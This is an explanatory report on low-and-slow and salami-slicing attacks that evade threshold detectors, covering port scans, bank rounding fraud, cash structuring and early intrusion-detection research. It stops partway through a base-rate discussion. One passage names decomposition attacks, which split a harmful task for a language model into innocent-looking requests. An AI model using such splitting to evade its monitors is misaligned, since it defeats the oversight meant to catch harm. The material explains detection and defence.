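# Salami-slicing and low-and-slow attacks: how harm split into small steps escapes detectors, from bank fraud to AI agents

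## What a low-and-slow attack is, and what it exploits

A low-and-slow attack escapes a monitoring system because the attacker divides it into steps too small, too widely spaced or too ordinary to attract attention. Dividing an attack this way is called salami slicing, a term from bank fraud, where a thief takes a trivial sum from each of many accounts. The same pattern occurs wherever software monitors a stream of activity, including in ledgers, on networks, in factories and, more recently, in the use of language models and AI agents (language models that run in a loop, calling tools and reading the results).

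In all of these attacks, the harm depends on everything the attacker does, added together. The attacks exploit the fact that the monitoring system usually adds up only a small part of this, such as one account's activity over one minute.

### A scan that takes four hours

Suppose a network administrator wants to catch port scans. A port is a numbered entry point on a computer, and a scan tries many ports to find which ones respond. The administrator sets a rule that raises an alarm when one network address makes 20 connection attempts within 60 seconds.

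Each attempt is an *event*. The rule is a *detector*, meaning any rule or model that reads events and raises an alarm when a score passes a set level, the *threshold*. Here the score is the number of events, and the threshold is 20. The 60 seconds are the *window*, the period over which the detector calculates the score. The detector adds up events for each address, so the address is the *unit of aggregation*. The unit could also be an account, a person or a session.

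The rule is artificial, but its form is standard. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), still the final edition of the US standards institute's guidance, uses a limit on failed connection attempts in 60 seconds as its example of a threshold. Products ship with similar settings. Trellix's *ips brute-force threshold* describes an alarm for more than 5 failed logins to or from one address in a rolling 60 seconds, and Nozomi Networks' *DDOS Defense* gives a default for port scans of 100 attempts in 10 seconds.

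An attacker who scans 1,000 ports at one attempt every 15 seconds makes about 4 attempts a minute, far below the threshold of 20. The whole scan takes 4 hours 10 minutes and never triggers the alarm.

The rule still slows an attack by limiting it to 19 attempts a minute, so trying 1,000 ports would take about 53 minutes. But that rate allows 27,360 attempts a day, and the rule doesn't limit the number of days.

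The administrator can catch slower scans by lowering the ratio of threshold to window, but this also flags more harmless traffic. If the threshold stays at 20 and the window grows to an hour, the slow scan triggers the alarm in under five minutes. Many harmless machines also make 20 connection attempts in an hour, so they trigger it too. Raising the threshold in proportion, to 1,200 an hour, restores the old limit on the average rate, and the slow scan, at 240 an hour, passes again.

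An alarm about harmless activity is a *false alarm*, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Rates that look tiny can be ruinous, because detectors make so many judgements. A network of 500 machines produces 720,000 machine-minutes a day. If the detector judges each one separately and wrongly flags one in a thousand, somebody has 720 false alarms to read every day. This is a practical problem with slow scans in particular: *IDS Strategy*, a chapter of *Intrusion Detection with Snort*, warns that a setting low enough to catch them can make the scan detector unusable. (Against ordinary scans, the documentation of the scanning tool Nmap concedes, threshold detectors "work pretty well".)

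### Four ways to slice

An attacker can get under a threshold by slowing down, which divides the attack by time, or by dividing it by amount, identity or meaning. This report calls each step of a divided attack a *slice*.

Slicing by amount makes each step small in the unit the detector measures. In *Salami Fraud* (2002), Kabay mentions an embezzler who took 20 to 30 cents from each of hundreds of accounts, two or three times a year. Most victims would not bother to trace such a discrepancy, so each customer was in effect a detector that watched only one account and ignored discrepancies below a few dollars.

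Slicing by time spreads the steps out so that few fall within any one time window, as in the port scan. According to Akamai's *What Is a Low and Slow Attack?*, attackers also guess passwords slowly to avoid triggering an account lockout.

An attacker who slices by identity spreads the steps across many identities, such as IP addresses, that a detector counts separately. Akamai describes password guessing from networks of thousands to millions of hijacked machines, each of which can stay well within any per-address limit.

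Slicing by meaning splits an attack into steps that are harmless alone but harmful in combination. Unlike in other kinds of slicing, the steps need not be small, slow or anonymous. For example, copying a staff list, resetting a forgotten password and opening a remote connection are each routine, but together they can cause harm. The equivalent for language models is a *decomposition attack*, which divides a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

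These four are independent, although people often treat them as one because of the phrase "low and slow". If an attacker divides the same 1,000 ports among 100 addresses, ten ports each, all of the attempts can arrive within a minute, and no address comes near 20. That attack is finely divided but very fast. A program that takes one cent from each of a million bank accounts in one overnight run is fast too. An embezzler who makes one large transfer a year is slow without being low. Kabay's embezzler, who took small sums from many accounts a few times a year, combined slicing by amount with a slow schedule.

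So a longer window doesn't help detect the scan from 100 addresses, and adding up activity across all addresses doesn't help detect a slow scan if the count still resets each minute. The useful total may also be an unexpected one. In the overnight theft, each victim loses only a cent, but the account that receives the money grows by $10,000. The bank can spot the theft if it totals the transfers by recipient, but not if it totals them by victim.

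Adding up scores over a longer period or more users does not catch an attack sliced by meaning, because if a detector scores each step zero, the total is still zero. The monitor has to keep some record of what the steps were and judge them together.

### The argument against a detector without memory

Behind all this is a short argument that a patient attacker can do unlimited harm. It has four premises.

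- The detector has no memory. Whether a step raises an alarm depends on that step alone.
- The attacker has a kind of step that raises no alarm and adds at least a fixed amount of harm, *g*.
- Harm adds up, and nobody undoes the earlier steps.
- The attacker can repeat the step without limit.

After *n* steps the total harm is at least *n* × *g*. For any total *H*, however large, the harm exceeds *H* once *n* is greater than *H*/*g*, and no alarm has sounded. At 25 cents a slice, it takes just over four million slices to pass a million dollars.

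The argument depends on the slice staying a fixed size. If the attacker started with one dollar and had to halve the slice each time to stay unnoticed, the total would never reach two dollars, however long the theft went on. But a detector without memory applies the same test each time, so a slice that passes once will still pass the thousandth time.

A window gives a detector a little memory, but the same argument applies if a "step" is a minute's worth of activity that stays under the threshold. Some systems have even less memory than the length of the window suggests. Cisco's *Intrusion Event Thresholds Configuration* describes a count that returns to zero when the period ends, in a setting that controls which events the system logs and displays. If a detector with a threshold of 20 reset its count this way, 19 attempts just before the reset and 19 just after would raise no alarm, even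 though 38 had arrived almost together. A rolling window avoids this problem by counting all 38 together.

The most doubtful premise in practice is that a slice *never* raises an alarm. If each step instead has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered, the attacker gets through 1,000 steps unnoticed about 37% of the time, and through 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. Fine slicing then works against the attacker, because each extra step is another chance to be caught. Random audits, which Kabay calls the only hope against salami fraud, rely on this effect. But they work only if the auditor can recognise a slice on inspection, and an auditor who checks one innocent-looking step of an attack sliced by meaning learns nothing.

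### What a defence can change

Lowering the threshold does not bound the total an attacker can take. It shrinks *g*, so the attacker needs more steps. Halving the permitted slice, for example, doubles the number of steps needed for the same theft. This may still help, since a four-year theft is harder to sustain than a two-year one, but to bound the total, a defender has to make one of the argument's other premises false.

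Giving the detector **memory** removes a condition the attack depends on, that the detector judges each step alone. Engineers who protect industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and other plant, have studied this option closely because a false sensor reading that drifts slowly can push a physical process a long way. Their detectors compare each reading with a prediction and examine the difference, called the residual. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes stateless from stateful tests. A stateless test compares each new residual with a threshold. A stateful test computes a running statistic from successive residuals, such as an average over a window, a weighted average that favours recent readings, or a CUSUM (cumulative sum), which is a running total of small excesses over normal. More generally, a *stateful monitor*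 is any monitor that uses information from earlier events to judge later ones.

Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. The average of 100 independent readings fluctuates only a tenth as much as a single reading, so the operator can set the threshold ten times closer to normal for the same false-alarm rate. A small, steady push that is hidden in any one reading then stands out. Some later methods still don't combine readings over time. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that a classical family of detectors based on principal component analysis has no memory over time and so has difficulty with gradual attacks that exploit slow sensor drift.

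An attacker can still do undetected harm when the detector has memory. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) analyses "zero-alarm" attacks, which keep the detector's score at or below the threshold at every moment. The analysis deliberately assumes a worst-case attacker, who has perfect knowledge of the plant and the detector and controls every sensor. The need to stay hidden limits even this attacker. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) summarises earlier work that measured how much damage an attack can do without being detected. That work rated detectors by the expected time between false alarms and by the largest deviation an undetected attack could cause per unit of time, and found that stateful tests performed better.

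Such comparisons are fair only if both detectors raise false alarms equally often. In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021), the experimenters set the thresholds of a stateless and a stateful detector so that each would give a false alarm every 20 time steps on average, assuming random, independent noise. The paper explains that operators don't know the attack or the attacker in advance, so they often pick the smallest threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate. That choice also determines how much harm an attacker can do undetected, even though nobody decided that this amount was acceptable.

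**Caps** limit the total number of steps an attacker can take. If a bank blocks automatic transfers over one dollar and allows each account only 1,000 automatic transfers, at most $1,000 can leave the account this way. Lockouts after several wrong passwords work on the same principle. A cap requires the system to store at least a counter for each account, or for whatever other unit it tracks, so an attacker who can open new accounts can restart the count. If the counter resets every hour, it limits the rate of steps but not the total. Caps also block honest people who do a lot, and unlike an alarm, they do so before anyone has reviewed the case.

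**Repair** limits the buildup of harm that a low-and-slow attack relies on. Suppose a thief takes $100 a month and the bank, through routine reconciliation, recovers a tenth of the outstanding loss each month. The loss levels off at $1,000, even if no detector identifies the thief. Changing passwords regularly similarly limits how many working passwords an intruder can collect one at a time. But some harm can't be repaired, such as the exposure of a secret that the attacker has already read.

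### The other meaning of "low and slow"

Security companies also use "low and slow" for a type of denial-of-service attack, which aims to make a server unavailable. Akamai gives this as the main definition and slow password guessing as another use of the phrase.

The best-known example is Slowloris, a tool from 2009. A web server can keep only a limited number of connections open. Slowloris opens many of them and sends part of a request on each. It sends another fragment now and then but never completes the request, so the server keeps waiting for the rest. When every available connection is tied up this way, legitimate visitors can't get in. R.U.D.Y. (short for "R-U-Dead-Yet?") has the same effect, but it works by submitting the contents of a web form extremely slowly.

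A password guesser goes slowly to avoid notice and would go faster if nobody were counting attempts. But Slowloris has to be slow, because an unfinished request occupies a connection only while it stays unfinished. The server recovers once the connections are closed, so the harm doesn't build up over months. A successful attack is also obvious to anyone who tries to visit the site.

The two meanings overlap in that the detector adds up the wrong quantity. Slowloris produces too little traffic to set off an alarm on traffic volume, so the detector should count the connections held open instead. Akamai therefore recommends monitoring connection tables and server threads. Administrators can also limit the connections per address or cut off clients that send too slowly.

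### Where the salami comes from

In politics, "salami tactics" usually refers to how Mátyás Rákosi's Hungarian communists eliminated their rivals piece by piece after the Second World War. It is less clear how the word reached computer crime. Kabay reports two explanations among security specialists. One is that the thief cuts thin slices, as one does from a salami, and the other is that the thief builds something substantial out of scraps, as in making a salami.

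The term was in use by 7 February 1979, when the computer-crime researcher Donn Parker explained "salamis" to American television viewers in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Computer Crime*. That predates the earliest example in Word Spy's dictionary entry *salami attack*, a newspaper article from 1988. Parker described a program that takes very small amounts from very many accounts and moves them to a favoured one, so that no victim loses enough to complain about. The standard illustration is a bank programmer who collects the fractions of a cent left over from interest calculations.

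In a 2007 blog post, *The first salami attack?*, Adam Shostack asked readers for the first documented theft or attempted theft of this kind. Six months later, he added a reference one of them had supplied, Thomas Whiteside's 1978 book *Computer Capers*.

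## Fraud in small amounts since the 1960s

Rounding theft, in which a bank programmer collects leftover fractions of a cent, is the best-known kind of salami slicing, but there is less evidence that anyone has ever done it than there is for any other kind. Frauds that take a few dollars at a time have led to criminal charges and lawsuits. Splitting cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold is common enough that the United States has a separate law against it.

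### Half a cent from a million accounts

An account that holds $15.86 and earns 2.6% interest is due 41.236 cents, which the bank must round to 41 or 42. Suppose a dishonest programmer changes the software so that it always rounds down and sends the leftover fractions to their own account. The leftovers are spread roughly evenly between zero and one cent, so they average about half a cent. If the bank has a million accounts and pays interest monthly, the programmer collects about $5,000 a month, while each customer loses less than a cent a month.

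Donn Parker works through a subtler version in *Computer Crime: Criminal Justice Resource Manual* (1989), which he wrote for the US Justice Department. His bank rounds to the nearest cent, so some accounts leave a small surplus and others a small shortfall. An honest program carries the running difference from one account to the next, and adds a cent to the current account or takes one away whenever the difference passes one cent. The dishonest program saves every surplus for the last account on the list, which belongs to the programmer, and leaves the shortfalls to the other customers. In Parker's example, 18 accounts hold $3,294.26 before interest and $3,379.91 afterwards under either program. The dishonest program leaves the programmer's account 3 cents too high and four others a cent too low, though the honest program would also have had to take one of those four cents from some account.

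Parker estimates that this would bring in $300 per interest payment at a bank with 180,000 accounts. The long-run average is a little lower. Only half the accounts leave a surplus, and those surpluses average a quarter of a cent, which works out to an eighth of a cent per account. A million accounts would yield about $1,250 a month, a quarter of what the cruder method brings in.

### Why the books still balance

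Banks check their totals every day. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction as a credit in one ledger and a debit in another, so all the ledgers together should add up to zero. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that this check stops a programmer from simply typing in a larger balance, so the money has to come from some other account.

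Rounding theft passes a check that adds up all the accounts, because moving money between them doesn't change the total. Anderson makes the same point about the formal model of bookkeeping security that Dave Clark and Dave Wilson published in 1987. The model requires transactions to preserve the balance, but it doesn't prevent a payment into the wrong account.

The check works better against someone who alters one record and misses its counterpart. Kabay gives the example of Cliff Stoll, who investigated a 75-cent discrepancy between two accounting systems at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratories. Stoll found an unknown user, then learned that somebody was altering the usage records to hide the intrusion.

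Customers are unlikely to spot rounding theft by checking their own accounts. In Parker's example, even the honest program leaves five of the 18 accounts a cent away from the correctly rounded figure, so a missing cent is not unusual. Few customers would check ten years of statements for such small sums, but those who did would have better evidence. Honest rounding errors mostly cancel and would leave a difference of a few cents, whereas the cruder theft would have taken about 60 cents.

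Again, only the receiving account stands out, because it gains $5,000 in a month when the interest on its balance might be a few dollars. An auditor who recalculates the interest on that account will find the fraud at once. Parker lists this as one of only two known ways to discover it, the other being to read the program's instructions. It is hard to know which account to check, because the thief can use a false name or an accomplice and switch accounts from time to time.

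The auditor can avoid this problem by checking every account. Parker called reconciling all accounts with all transactions over a long period "a monumental and expensive task", though a computer can now easily recalculate a million interest payments. He suggested that investigators concentrate on the few people with the skills and access to commit the fraud. Many banks also encouraged employees to bank with them, and audited employees' accounts more closely than others. A thief could respond by splitting up the proceeds as well, for example by sending $5 a month to each of 1,000 accounts, but would then have to open all those accounts and collect the money from them.

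### Stories without a culprit

In the earliest story, a programmer at a New York bank supposedly took fractions of pennies from many accounts in 1967. According to O'Reilly's *The Growth of High-Tech Crime*, nobody was convicted and nobody has established what happened.

Several other stories come from Whiteside's *Computer Capers*, which Snopes' *The Salami Technique* quotes at length. One closely matches Kabay's story of the embezzler who took 20 to 30 cents at a time, so the two versions are probably not independent. Whiteside puts the number of checking accounts at 300 but names neither the bank nor the thief. Taking 30 cents three times a year from each of 300 accounts would yield only $270, an oddly small sum for a crime that could end a bank employee's career.

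Whiteside also describes two programmers at a large New York garment firm who added two cents a week to the federal tax withheld from each colleague's pay. They credited the money to their own tax records and received it as tax refunds. Even with 1,000 colleagues, the scheme would have earned the pair a total of about $1,040 a year. Kabay tells much the same story, again without naming the firm or the culprits.

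Snopes calls one story about rounding theft a legend. In it, a programmer at a mail-order company diverted the odd cents from sales commissions to a fictitious salesman called Zwana. The programmer chose the name because the computer processed accounts alphabetically and the last account was the easiest place to send the leftovers. After three years, the company decided to honour the first and last names on its commission list as a publicity exercise, and discovered that Zwana didn't exist. If it did happen, the company caught the thief only by accident, when it looked at a recipient of the money.

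By 1989, Parker had been explaining salami techniques to the public for a decade. He wrote that year that there were no proven cases of rounding theft, and he knew of few reported cases of any salami technique. In a comment on Adam Shostack's 2007 blog post, one reader said they had searched for a documented case and found none.

The lack of convictions doesn't prove that nobody committed rounding theft. Parker thought investigators could rarely uncover a salami fraud in full at a reasonable cost. But experienced auditors told him that they had known about the rounding trick since before computers, and that a good auditor looks for it. The safest conclusion is that rounding theft is feasible and may have happened, but the famous examples are not evidence of how often it occurred.

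### Cases that reached the authorities

Kabay also collects three cases with dates, places and criminal charges. None of them involves fractions of a cent.

In January 1993, a federal grand jury in Fort Lauderdale accused four executives of a Florida rental-car franchise of defrauding at least 47,000 customers. They had allegedly changed the billing program to overstate the capacity of each car's fuel tank by five gallons, so that from 1988 to 1991 customers who returned a car without filling it paid for petrol that the tank couldn't hold. Each customer lost between $2 and $15, for a total of between $94,000 and $705,000.

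The second case involved one thief and one victim. A 22-year-old Taco Bell worker in Maryland reprogrammed a drive-up cash register to record each $2.99 item as a one-cent sale, and pocketed the other $2.98. He had taken $3,600, in about 1,200 slices, by the time he was caught. In January 1997 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, with six suspended. According to one account that Kabay relays, managers had noticed something wrong but blamed the hardware or software, and learned the truth only when he bragged to co-workers.

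In October 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men with fitting petrol pumps with chips that overstated the amount sold. The chips made the pumps deliver the right amount when a customer asked for five or ten gallons, because inspectors typically tested those amounts. More frequent or randomly timed inspections of the same kind would therefore have found nothing. The fraud came to light because a growing number of customers complained that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold.

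These cases are better evidence than Whiteside's, but they are a skewed sample. A theft of $10 is easier to notice and prove than a theft of half a cent, so the frauds that reach court will tend to be the ones that took the most each time.

### One small charge on each card

The largest scheme came to court in 2010, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued 16 sham companies and one or more unknown people, alleging that they had put bogus charges on credit and debit cards. The alleged charges ranged from 20 cents to $10 and totaled more than $10 million from over a million consumers. CRN's *FTC Cracks Down On Micropayment Credit Card Scam* puts the alleged total at $9.5 million from 1.35 million cards over four years, usually with one charge per card. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Preliminary Injunction with Asset Freeze and Other Equitable Relief*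 (2010) froze the defendants' assets while the case continued.

According to CRN's figures, the average loss per card was about $7. A bank that examined one card's history would have seen a small payment to an unfamiliar shop, which is ordinary. A longer history wouldn't have helped, because most cards were charged only once. Most cardholders didn't notice the payment or didn't dispute it. Those who rang the number on their statement reached a dead line or a recorded message, and nobody called them back.

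The pattern appears only if someone groups the charges by merchant. The defendants apparently expected this, because they also split the charges among many merchant accounts. According to the FTC, they opened more than 100 accounts with card processors, under names resembling those of real companies. Each fake merchant had a website, a virtual office near the real company and that company's tax number. CRN's total averages about 13,500 cards and $95,000 per account over four years if spread over 100 accounts, which could pass for the sales of a small shop.

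The fraud is easier to see when the accounts are grouped by the company behind them, since 16 companies would have received almost $600,000 each. To group them this way, the processors would have had to discover that merchants with different names and addresses were paying into the same company's bank account. The companies sent the money to banks in six countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. At least 14 people in the United States had set up the companies and passed on the money, after answering spam that advertised a job as a finance manager.

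### Cash deposits just under $10,000

Structuring means splitting a cash transaction to avoid a report to the government. The slices hide a large movement of cash, which may come from crime, rather than take anything from a victim.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 authorised the US Treasury to require reports on cash transactions but didn't specify an amount. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. That threshold still applies, and banks, casinos and other financial businesses must report cash transactions above it. At first, a customer with $45,000 in cash could avoid a report by making five deposits of $9,000.

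In 1987, the Treasury added an aggregation rule. If a bank knows that several cash transactions are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one when they total more than $10,000 in or out in a business day. The rule covers all of the bank's branches and some cash machines. Because it counts transactions made on someone's behalf, sending five couriers with $9,000 each to pay into one account doesn't avoid a report.

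This catches the five deposits if they are all made on one day at one bank. It misses one deposit a day for five days, or one at each of five banks, because each bank adds up only its own transactions for a single day.

Congress dealt with this gap by making the splitting itself a crime. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 created an offence, now in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, of structuring transactions to evade the reporting requirement. The offence has no time limit within which the transactions must fall, so deposits over several months and at several banks can count, but prosecutors have to prove that the customer intended to evade the requirement.

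In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court made it harder to prosecute structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid reports to the government. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He plainly meant to avoid the reports, but the law punished only "willful" violations, and the Court held 5–4 that prosecutors also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, though prosecutors must still show that the defendant knew about the reports and meant to evade them.

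Banks also look for structuring. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to make them file a *suspicious activity report* when a transaction looks criminal, including when cash amounts seem designed to stay under $10,000. A deposit of $9,900 can therefore attract more attention than one of $10,100. GAO counted more than 900,000 reported instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Many of the law enforcement officials it interviewed thought a main benefit of the threshold was that it pushes criminals into behaviour banks can recognise.

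Some honest customers behave the same way. Bank employees told GAO that people who are uncomfortable giving personal details sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up. The bank must then file a suspicious activity report, which contains the customer's personal details and a description of what the customer did.

### Lower thresholds near the Mexican border

The Treasury can also lower the threshold in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. Since 2025, its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has lowered it near the Mexican border for businesses such as currency exchanges, cheque cashers and money transmitters. The first order set a threshold of $200 in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas, according to regreport.info's *FinCEN order ramps up CTR filing by money services businesses* (March 2025).

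Six months later, FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000. FinCEN meant the change to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*, but the new order also extended the requirement from ZIP codes to entire counties. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a further version of the order, in force from 7 March to 2 September 2026, that covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas.

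FinCEN's current order, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It applies to cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in listed ZIP codes in five Texas counties and three in New Mexico. Some Texas businesses are exempt for now because courts have barred the government from applying the original order to them.

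These orders make structuring harder but don't prevent it. Someone with $45,000 in cash needs five transactions to stay under the national threshold, about 45 to stay under $1,000 and about 225 to stay under $200. FinCEN seems to expect some people to try, since the current order encourages businesses to report transactions that seem designed to evade the $1,000 threshold.

### What the reports cost

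The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions has fallen in real terms for half a century because the Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. Banks and other businesses filed 20.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%, and adjusting it fully for inflation would have cut it by at least 90%.

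This complaint dates back to at least 1994, when GAO's *Money Laundering* found that the volume of reports made them difficult and expensive to analyse. Nearly 50 million had been filed since the programme began. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that his department was working on higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

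Nobody knows exactly how many of the reports concern harmless transactions. The nearest official measure is how many of them investigators open. Of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal. This figure may understate how many reports investigators read, because they can read a summary in the portal without opening the report, and some agencies use their own copies of the data. It may also overstate the number, because an investigator can download thousands of reports at once and read none of them. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that the reports largely reflect lawful activity. Among reports that give the customer's industry, the most common industries are food shops, restaurants and petrol stations, which handle a lot of cash.

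Still, the other 94.6% aren't false alarms, because a cash report doesn't accuse anyone. Investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. An estimated 91% of the agencies that GAO surveyed considered the reports important to investigations or prosecutions, and 76% thought a higher threshold would hurt their work. The reports seldom seem to start cases, though few agencies keep count. The tax authority's criminal investigation branch, which does, traced about 35 new cases a year to them from 2020 to 2022. Most agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and an estimated 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

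FinCEN estimates that a report takes about eight minutes to file, and GAO calculates from FinCEN's figures that each one costs about $3.40 on average. At that rate, the reports for 2023 took 2.8 million hours and cost $71 million. Several banks and credit unions told GAO that the true cost was between $10 and $81 per report, which would put the total between $209 million and $1.7 billion.

The aggregation rule adds work that doesn't appear in the number of reports. A bank can't tell in advance whether someone who deposits $600 in the morning will return with $9,500 in the afternoon. One large bank therefore records the identity of anyone who brings in $500 or more, and other banks do so for every cash transaction. Three large banks, however, read the rule as not requiring them to record identities below $10,000. The work is harder for casinos, because many of their customers are not members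 and staff sometimes need surveillance to tell which transactions belong to the same person. Industry representatives told GAO that a casino usually takes 7 to 12 hours to review and add up one day's transactions.

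## Counting events in a time window, 1980 to 2002

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed one of the earliest intrusion detectors, a program that would run once a day on the records a client's mainframe computers already kept for billing. It would process one day's records at a time, much as banks must add up a customer's cash for each business day.

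### What the first detectors counted

The program examined one *session* at a time, meaning one continuous use of the computer by one user. It measured how long the session lasted and how much data passed in and out, then compared these figures with the same user's earlier sessions on the same set of files. If a figure was more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average, the program reported the session to a security officer. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) The program also applied the same fixed limits to every user.

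The report stated that this would miss small amounts of misuse, such as an employee printing Snoopy calendars or extracting two extra records of data. An employee could take two extra records in every session without any session standing out.

The report also mentioned that comparing the average of a whole day's sessions with the long-run average could narrow this gap. Suppose a user runs 25 sessions in a day, each one standard deviation above normal and so well below the limit of 2.58. The average of 25 independent sessions has a standard deviation one-fifth that of a single session, so the day's average is five of its own standard deviations above normal. The prototype collected the statistics for this test but did not use them.

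To keep the history file to a reasonable size, the prototype deleted a user's history for a set of files after 15 days without activity. When the user returned, the program reported a new record and applied the fixed limits, but it had no average to compare the session with. If someone opened the same files only every three weeks, the program would never compare their sessions with their past use.

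Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) describes a more general framework with three kinds of measurement. An event counter records how often something happens in a set period, such as logins in an hour or wrong passwords in a minute. An interval timer measures the gap between two related events, such as successive logins to an account. A resource measure adds up consumption, such as the pages a user prints in a day.

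The detector can compare the result with a fixed limit or with the average and spread of past values. For the second test, Denning used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the share of values more than *d* standard deviations from the average to 1/*d*², whatever pattern the values follow. With the limit set at 2.58 standard deviations, at most 15% of harmless sessions will exceed it. If the values follow a bell curve, only 1% will. So 1,000 harmless sessions a day might produce 10 false alarms or as many as 150, depending on how people use the computer.

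Denning also recognised that simple counts would miss slow changes. Her model included time-series analysis, which accounts for the order and timing of observations and can detect gradual but significant shifts in behaviour. She noted that it would require more computation.

### Why scan detectors used short windows

Network products combined two of these options, an event counter and a fixed limit, which took little computation. To detect scans, they raised an alarm when one source address probed *N* ports or machines within *M* seconds.

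Even this rule needs a fair amount of memory, because the detector has to store every machine a source has contacted to avoid counting it twice. Suppose a busy network produces 10,000 new source-destination pairs every second, and each pair takes 16 bytes. One minute of traffic then needs about 10 megabytes, an hour needs 576 megabytes and 30 days need 415 gigabytes. An hour's worth would have strained an ordinary server in 2000.

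In *Stochastic Analysis of Horizontal IP Scanning* (2012), Leonard, Yao and colleagues worked out how a program's method of discarding old counts affects its chance of detecting a scan. They studied scans that probe the same port on many machines and modelled the rules of Snort and Bro, two widely used intrusion-detection programs.

In their model of Snort, the count for each source resets to zero at the end of every period. In their model of Bro, the count resets only when the source has gone a full period without trying another machine that fails to respond, so a steady scan can keep its count from resetting.

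The table gives some of the default settings that Leonard and colleagues collected. The last column, calculated from these settings, gives the shortest gap between probes at which a steady scan escapes detection.

| Program | When the count returns to zero | Period | Machines probed before an alarm | Gap at which a steady scan escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | On schedule | 60 seconds | 5 | 15 seconds |
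| Juniper | On schedule | 2 minutes | 50 | 2.4 seconds |
| NIKSUN | On schedule | 5 minutes | 200 | 1.5 seconds |
| Bro | After inactivity | 10 minutes | 20 | 10 minutes |
| Psad | After inactivity | 1 hour | 5 | 1 hour |

The length of a rule's window does not by itself determine which scans the rule catches. NIKSUN's window is five times as long as Snort's, but its threshold is 40 times as high, so a scan must be much faster to trigger it. Bro's window is ten times as long as Snort's, and it catches scans up to 40 times slower than Snort can. But Bro has to run a separate timer for every source and keep longer lists of the machines each source has tried.

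These figures overstate the detectors' performance because the model assumes that none of the probed machines responds, which is the best case for Bro, and that every source that reaches the threshold is identified as a scanner.

### A fast scan that looks slow

A scan of the whole internet can be extremely fast and still look slow from each network it reaches. A single machine that probed all 4.3 billion addresses of the older internet address system in 24 hours would send about 49,700 probes a second. If it went through the addresses in order, it would cover a network of 256 addresses in a few thousandths of a second, and any rule in the table with a low enough threshold would catch it. If it went through them in random order, the same network would receive about one probe every five or six minutes.

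Leonard and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the chance that a Snort-type rule detects a random-order scan:

P(detection) ≈ 1 − *F*^(1/*q*)

Here *q* is the length of the window divided by the length of the scan, so the scan spans 1/*q* windows. *F* is the chance that any one window contains too few probes to raise an alarm, and *F* raised to the power 1/*q* is the chance that no window raises one.

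With Snort's settings, a 24-hour scan of 256 probes spans 1,440 windows. Each window has about a 1.2-in-a-million chance of containing five or more probes, so the chance of any alarm during the day is about 0.2%.

Bro's rule triggers if 20 probes arrive in a row with every gap between them shorter than ten minutes. About 83% of the gaps are that short, and the corresponding formula gives a 70% chance of detection. The two programs receive the same traffic, and their chances of detection differ only because of their settings and the way they discard counts.

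Both programs count each source separately, so an attacker can still evade them by splitting a scan across many machines. If 64 machines each probed four of the 256 addresses, none would reach Snort's threshold of five, however long the window.

A detector doesn't need memory if a single probe is suspicious enough. Leonard and colleagues give the example of a darknet, a block of addresses that no real machine uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so the detector can set its threshold at one probe.

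### Why most alarms are false

On a network that people use, the threshold has to be higher because most activity is harmless. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how rarely a detector must raise false alarms to be useful when attacks are rare.

His example is a small site with a few dozen computers that generate a million log records a day. He groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumes that two of these events are intrusions, so the *base rate* of intrusions is two in 100,000.

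Suppose a detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000. It correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events, yet it raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only 2 of its roughly 102 alarms, or about 2%, are real. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare its targets are.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

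P(intrusion | alarm) = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

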